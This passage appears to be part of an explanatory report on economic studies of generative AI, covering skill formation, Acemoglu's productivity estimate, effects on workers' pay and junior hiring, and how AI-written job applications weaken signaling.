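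How people use the tool seems to matter in writing and coding as well. In an experiment on student essays, Reyes found that students who had AI generate text lost their gains in quality once they no longer had it. Students who used it to explain concepts improved more when they wrote unaided a week later. In a trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) similarly reported lower comprehension with AI, except among people who used it for explanations. As with effort in the Argentine experiment, people chose how to use AI, so these patterns are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. They still suggest that the participants in 2023, who mostly submitted ChatGPT's text as it was, may not have kept their gains without it.

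Juniors can learn from AI in some settings. Law students who used it early in an assignment did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. Access to AI raised their performance on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points, without reducing their immediate understanding. Apprentices who already knew more about AI generally gained more, so access alone may open a new gap between people who can use it well and those who cannot.

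Experience may not always protect people's skills, either. Scientific American describes a study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they got an AI tool that flags precancerous growths, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. After they began using the tool, their detection rate fell significantly on days when it was unavailable. The study compared the two periods without randomly assigning doctors, so something else may have caused the drop.

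### What changes with stronger models

The most direct test would give similar people the same task, some with a weak model and others with a much stronger one. None of these experiments did that, so the effect of stronger models has to be inferred.

In the 2023 experiment, participants who earned high grades on their first task gained little in quality, probably because GPT-3.5 wrote no better than they did. A far stronger model should improve their texts too. The Argentine results fit this, since GPT-4.1 considerably helped even the higher-education group. Larger gains for strong workers do not necessarily widen the gap, because weak workers may gain even more.

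If the model can do the whole job, everyone can hand in equally good work, and the gap closes without weaker workers having to improve. Benzell and Myers get the same result when AI is better than every worker at every task. If the model does only part of the job, workers still differ in the rest, and the gap can grow, as it does in the lower rows of the worked example.

AI may be starting to outperform experienced attorneys at drafting patents, which is one part of their job. In-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Both companies have an interest in the technology, but if the lawyers are right, patent work will depend less on drafting skill and more on deciding what to protect and checking the drafts. Juniors have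 traditionally learned to check drafts partly by writing them.

Stronger models also make it easier to hand work to AI without understanding it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke problems into parts, directed the AI and reviewed its work critically. Novices more often delegated the work, copied the output and checked it only superficially. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to get less of the task done, so an employer who rewards only finished work may discourage the habits that novices need to learn.

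## How the result entered the debate on growth, jobs and inequality

When *Science* published the experiment in July 2023, Zhang told MIT News that the effects on time and quality were large enough to seem "pretty revolutionary, at least for certain types of work." But she said that wages, employment and shifts between sectors depend on many other factors, and that the paper had no evidence on those. Noy said it was too early to tell whether the technology would be good or bad.

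Zhang thought the right policy would depend on whether AI raised the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earned a lot. The experiment cannot settle this. The participants who gained most had written weak first texts, but they were college-educated professionals and not necessarily badly paid. A smaller gap among such people could leave the pay gap between grant writers and cleaners unchanged, or even widen it.

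In 2025 Zhang similarly described the study to MIT as early, concrete evidence of how much AI tools might matter at work. She also argued that policymakers should rely on evidence and keep in mind the people their policies affect, as well as companies' incentives and global economic conditions.

The Economic Report of the President, which the president's economic advisers prepare each year, also cited her work on generative AI in 2024 and 2025, according to Equitable Growth. The citations show that government economists considered the work relevant, but they don't show that any policy was based on it.

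### Acemoglu's estimate of the effect on growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) used the 40% time saving to estimate AI's effect on a whole economy. He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from given labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years.

His method relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in TFP is roughly the share of the economy that those tasks represent multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu needed four numbers:

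| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy where AI will replace or speed up work | 20% exposed to AI × 23% profitable to automate | 4.6% |
| Saving on the full cost of those tasks | 27% saving on labor × 53% labor share of costs | 14.3% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 4.6% × 14.3% | 0.66% |

The labor share of 53% is the value that reproduces his result from the other three numbers. One of those three, the 27%, is the average result of two experiments: Noy and Zhang's 40%, and 14% from an early version of the study of customer-support agents.

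If every affected task got the 40% saving, the gain in TFP would be 4.6% × 40% × 53%, or about 1%. With the customer-support figure alone, it would be about 0.3%. Even if AI cut labor costs to nothing in these tasks, the gain would be only 2.4%, because Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect just 4.6% of the economy. Anyone who expects AI to transform growth has to dispute that assumption or the method itself, since a larger saving in the writing experiment would not raise the estimate much.

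The 23% is the easiest number to dispute. It comes from a study of computer vision, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. A company may have to pay for custom software to inspect its products, while an employee can draft a press release with a chatbot that costs little or nothing. If companies could profitably use AI for all the exposed tasks, Acemoglu's estimate would rise from 0.66% to about 2.9%.

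The calculation also leaves out the improvement in quality that Noy and Zhang found. It is unclear how much this improvement would add, because a higher grade on a seven-point scale has no obvious monetary value.

Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applied the same method for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and projected larger gains, with AI raising TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. He put the initial savings at about 25%, close to Acemoglu's figure, but expected them to reach 40% over the coming decades. The main difference is that he counted 40% of the economy as exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share. Both used the same ratings of how much of each task AI could do, but Acemoglu included only tasks where it could do at least 90% of the work, while Arnon also included those where it could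 do 50 to 90%.

Arnon listed Noy and Zhang's experiment among seven studies of savings from AI, but in his table he reported their result as a 40% increase in speed. They found a 40% reduction in time, which is a 67% increase in speed. The 40% figure is still correct as an estimate of labor costs saved.

### What the growth estimates leave out

The more basic objection is that this method counts only savings on work that people already do. Electricity created products and occupations that no list of existing tasks would have included, and AI may do the same. It may also speed up scientific research, which would raise productivity even in tasks AI isn't used for. Arnon acknowledged that his projections leave out new products, new tasks and effects on innovation. Another problem is that both estimates start from savings measured with early chatbots. Arnon assumed the savings would grow as the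 tools improved, whereas Acemoglu applied the early average to a whole decade.

Acemoglu left these effects out because he thought AI was unlikely to produce large advances in science within ten years, and because he thought some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could do more harm than good. The first reason depends on a forecast of AI's abilities. The second is a fair warning against counting all new activity as progress, but it does not show that the harmful tasks will outweigh the useful ones.

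He worried mainly that 0.66% might be too high. He argued that the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many future uses will involve decisions that depend on context and have no objective measure of success. Adjusting for this lowered his estimate to 0.53%. Noy and Zhang's tasks partly fit his description of easy tasks, since they required no knowledge of a particular company and no fact-checking. But ChatGPT wrote good press releases, even though the disagreement among their graders showed that press releases have no objective measure of success either.

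Acemoglu told MIT that a gain of half a percent over ten years was "better than zero," but disappointing. His estimate and Noy and Zhang's result could both be right, because a tool can cut the time a person spends on a task by 40% even if that task is only a small part of the economy.

### Autor's hope for wider expertise

Zhang's advisor David Autor, in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, was more hopeful about inequality. He argued that computers had taken over routine work and made highly educated professionals more productive by giving them easier access to information. AI could instead help people with less training make some of the decisions now left to doctors, lawyers and software engineers, because it can support judgment as well as follow rules.

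Autor's main example, which doesn't involve AI, is nurse practitioners. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree, and they can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians used to do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor hoped that AI could help more occupations expand in this way, which would improve jobs for people without college degrees and make healthcare, education and legal services cheaper. He called this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable."

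The writing experiment supports part of Autor's argument, since weaker writers with ChatGPT produced work nearly as good as that of stronger ones. But Autor also thought that workers needed a foundation of training to use AI well. He compared it to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous in the hands of a home hobbyist. Participants who pasted in a finished press release were not using AI to extend their own expertise, so their results are a poor test of his argument.

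Acemoglu was less optimistic. He showed in his model that AI can increase inequality even when it makes low-skilled workers more productive at some of their tasks. He concluded from the data that AI would probably increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because its effects are spread more evenly across groups of workers. But he found no evidence that it would reduce pay inequality, and he expected the gap between capital and labor income to widen.

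### Why faster writing need not raise writers' pay

A writer who finishes each text in 40% less time can complete 67% more texts in a day. If clients kept paying the same price per text and had enough work to offer, the writer's hourly income would rise by 67%. But other writers have the same tool, and some will lower their prices to win work.

What happens to writers' jobs then depends on how many more texts clients order. Suppose that clients used to buy 100 texts, each of which took an hour. With ChatGPT, each takes 0.6 hours, and the total amount of work is:

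- if clients still order 100 texts: 60 hours
- if they order 130 texts: 78 hours
- if they order 200 texts: 120 hours

Orders have to rise by 67%, to 167 texts, to keep the original 100 hours of work. If competition lowered prices by the full 40%, orders would rise that much only if clients were quite sensitive to price. Such an increase is more plausible for grant applications than for press releases, since a company that announces two products a year has little use for a third release.

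More hours of work do not guarantee higher pay per hour, either. Autor argues that expertise earns a premium only if it is both necessary and scarce. He compared air traffic controllers, whose median pay was $132,250 in 2022, with crossing guards, whose median pay was $33,380. Both prevent collisions, but few people can direct air traffic without years of training. If ChatGPT supplies the prose, the writer's pay depends on the work that remains. Knowing a client's business or catching a damaging factual error may become more valuable. If the writer only has to type a prompt, many more people can do the job, and pay may fall even as output rises.

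Good writing has also been useful as a signal. A careful cover letter takes effort, so it suggests the applicant is capable and wants the job. The experiment showed how AI can weaken this signal. With ChatGPT, a person's first grade was a much weaker predictor of their second, so a client who saw only the second text would have learned less about its writer. Weaker writers may gain from this at first, but stronger writers lose a way to prove they are worth more, and clients may start choosing by price.

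### Earnings in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested whether using chatbots raises workers' earnings. In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalists and marketing professionals. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours and compared users with similar nonusers before and after ChatGPT's release.

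Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours after accounting for the fact that users had already earned more than nonusers before ChatGPT existed. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the release. Without that adjustment, users earned about 9% more than comparable nonusers if their employers encouraged chatbot use, and about 4% more if they didn't. They also found no effect for people who used chatbots daily, for those who reported saving over an hour a day, or for any occupation separately, although the occupation estimates are less precise because each covers fewer people.

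One reason may be that writing suited to ChatGPT is a small part of most jobs. In an earlier version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that users saved 3% of their time on average. A 40% saving on tasks that take up 7.5% of the working week would produce that figure. Even if a worker received the full value of the time saved, the raise would be too small to be noticeable.

Employers also have little reason to reward time savings that they did not ask for or cannot see. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs easier, and that some may overestimate how much time they save. Rigid pay scales do not fully explain the result, because the estimates were close to zero both for Danish teachers, whose pay is set mostly through collective agreements, and for marketers and software developers, who have more room to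 negotiate.

Chatbots did change what people did at work. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. This gives some support to critics who say estimates like Acemoglu's ignore new work. But about a third of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI output or handling ethics and compliance. Some of this work exists only because AI makes mistakes or, for teachers, because students use it for homework.

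Users were also more likely to have changed occupations. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and they tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful. This fits Autor's hope that AI can give people access to expertise they lack. It is weaker evidence than the result on earnings, because people may turn to chatbots to cope with an unfamiliar new occupation, and those who change jobs often get raises anyway.

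The study's main limitation is that it compares users with nonusers. If AI lowered pay for everyone in an occupation by the same amount, the comparison would not detect it. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this in several ways and found, for example, that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of Denmark's total hours and earnings. This makes a large hidden effect before 2025 unlikely, but the records end in December 2024, so they don't capture any effects of more capable models since then.

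### Hiring of junior workers

AI could leave the pay of current employees unchanged and still make it harder for newcomers to get hired. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for this effect in résumés and job postings covering about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. In the May 2026 version of their paper, junior employment at adopting firms had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in its trend.

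The firms mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. After 2023, their advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do. This plausibly fits with the writing experiment. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that AI can help less experienced workers most on a given task and still reduce the number a firm needs. If each junior gets more done and AI takes over some tasks entirely, the firm needs fewer juniors unless they move up into work that seniors used to do. The two economists found little sign of such a move.

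The timing is odd, though, because junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when few firms could have reorganized much work around AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back on hiring because they expected to automate junior work soon. They could not test this directly, and they note that the decline might be temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. The two studies define adoption very differently. Adoption meant encouraging chatbot use in the Danish study, which 43% of surveyed employers did, and advertising for an AI integrator in the American one, which only 3.7% of firms had done. These American adopters were unusually large and were probably planning bigger changes than an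 employer that tells its staff to try ChatGPT. The American result may therefore hold for them but not explain what happened to young workers in general.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose that remote work explains much of the decline. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Across occupations, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. The economists studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

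Greater exposure to AI, considered alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior, and remote work alone predicted a similar fall. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero.

This is a serious problem for studies that only compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Lambert and Schindler include in this group a well-known study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed US occupations. The problem is less serious for Hosseini and Lichtinger, who compared firms by a sign of actual adoption and accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm. But their design does not fully rule out remote work as an explanation, because remote work may have made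 juniors in particular less attractive to the same firms that invested in AI. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on jobs, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

The evidence on signaling is more direct. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business, in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers there receive around 60 applications within minutes, so they value any information beyond the price.

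Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fit the job. Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was informative because workers who put in more effort wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job. After the tools became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

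To estimate the consequences, the two economists built a model of the market before AI and removed written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, and without written proposals they had trouble showing they were worth it.

Galdin and Silbert observed the change in how employers responded to proposals, but the effects on hiring and wages come from their model. The model assumes that written proposals have become worthless and deliberately leaves out any productivity gain from AI. It also describes short coding contracts between strangers. An employer who can interview applicants or call their former managers depends less on what they write.

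Two other studies disagree on whether AI helps the applicants who use it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and found that access to the site's AI tool made cover letters more tailored, especially those of weaker writers, and increased callbacks. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but they got no more interviews because the improvements came in standardized passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. The tool was used for only a minority of the applications that Cui and colleagues studied, so its users may have had an advantage that would disappear once everyone had it.
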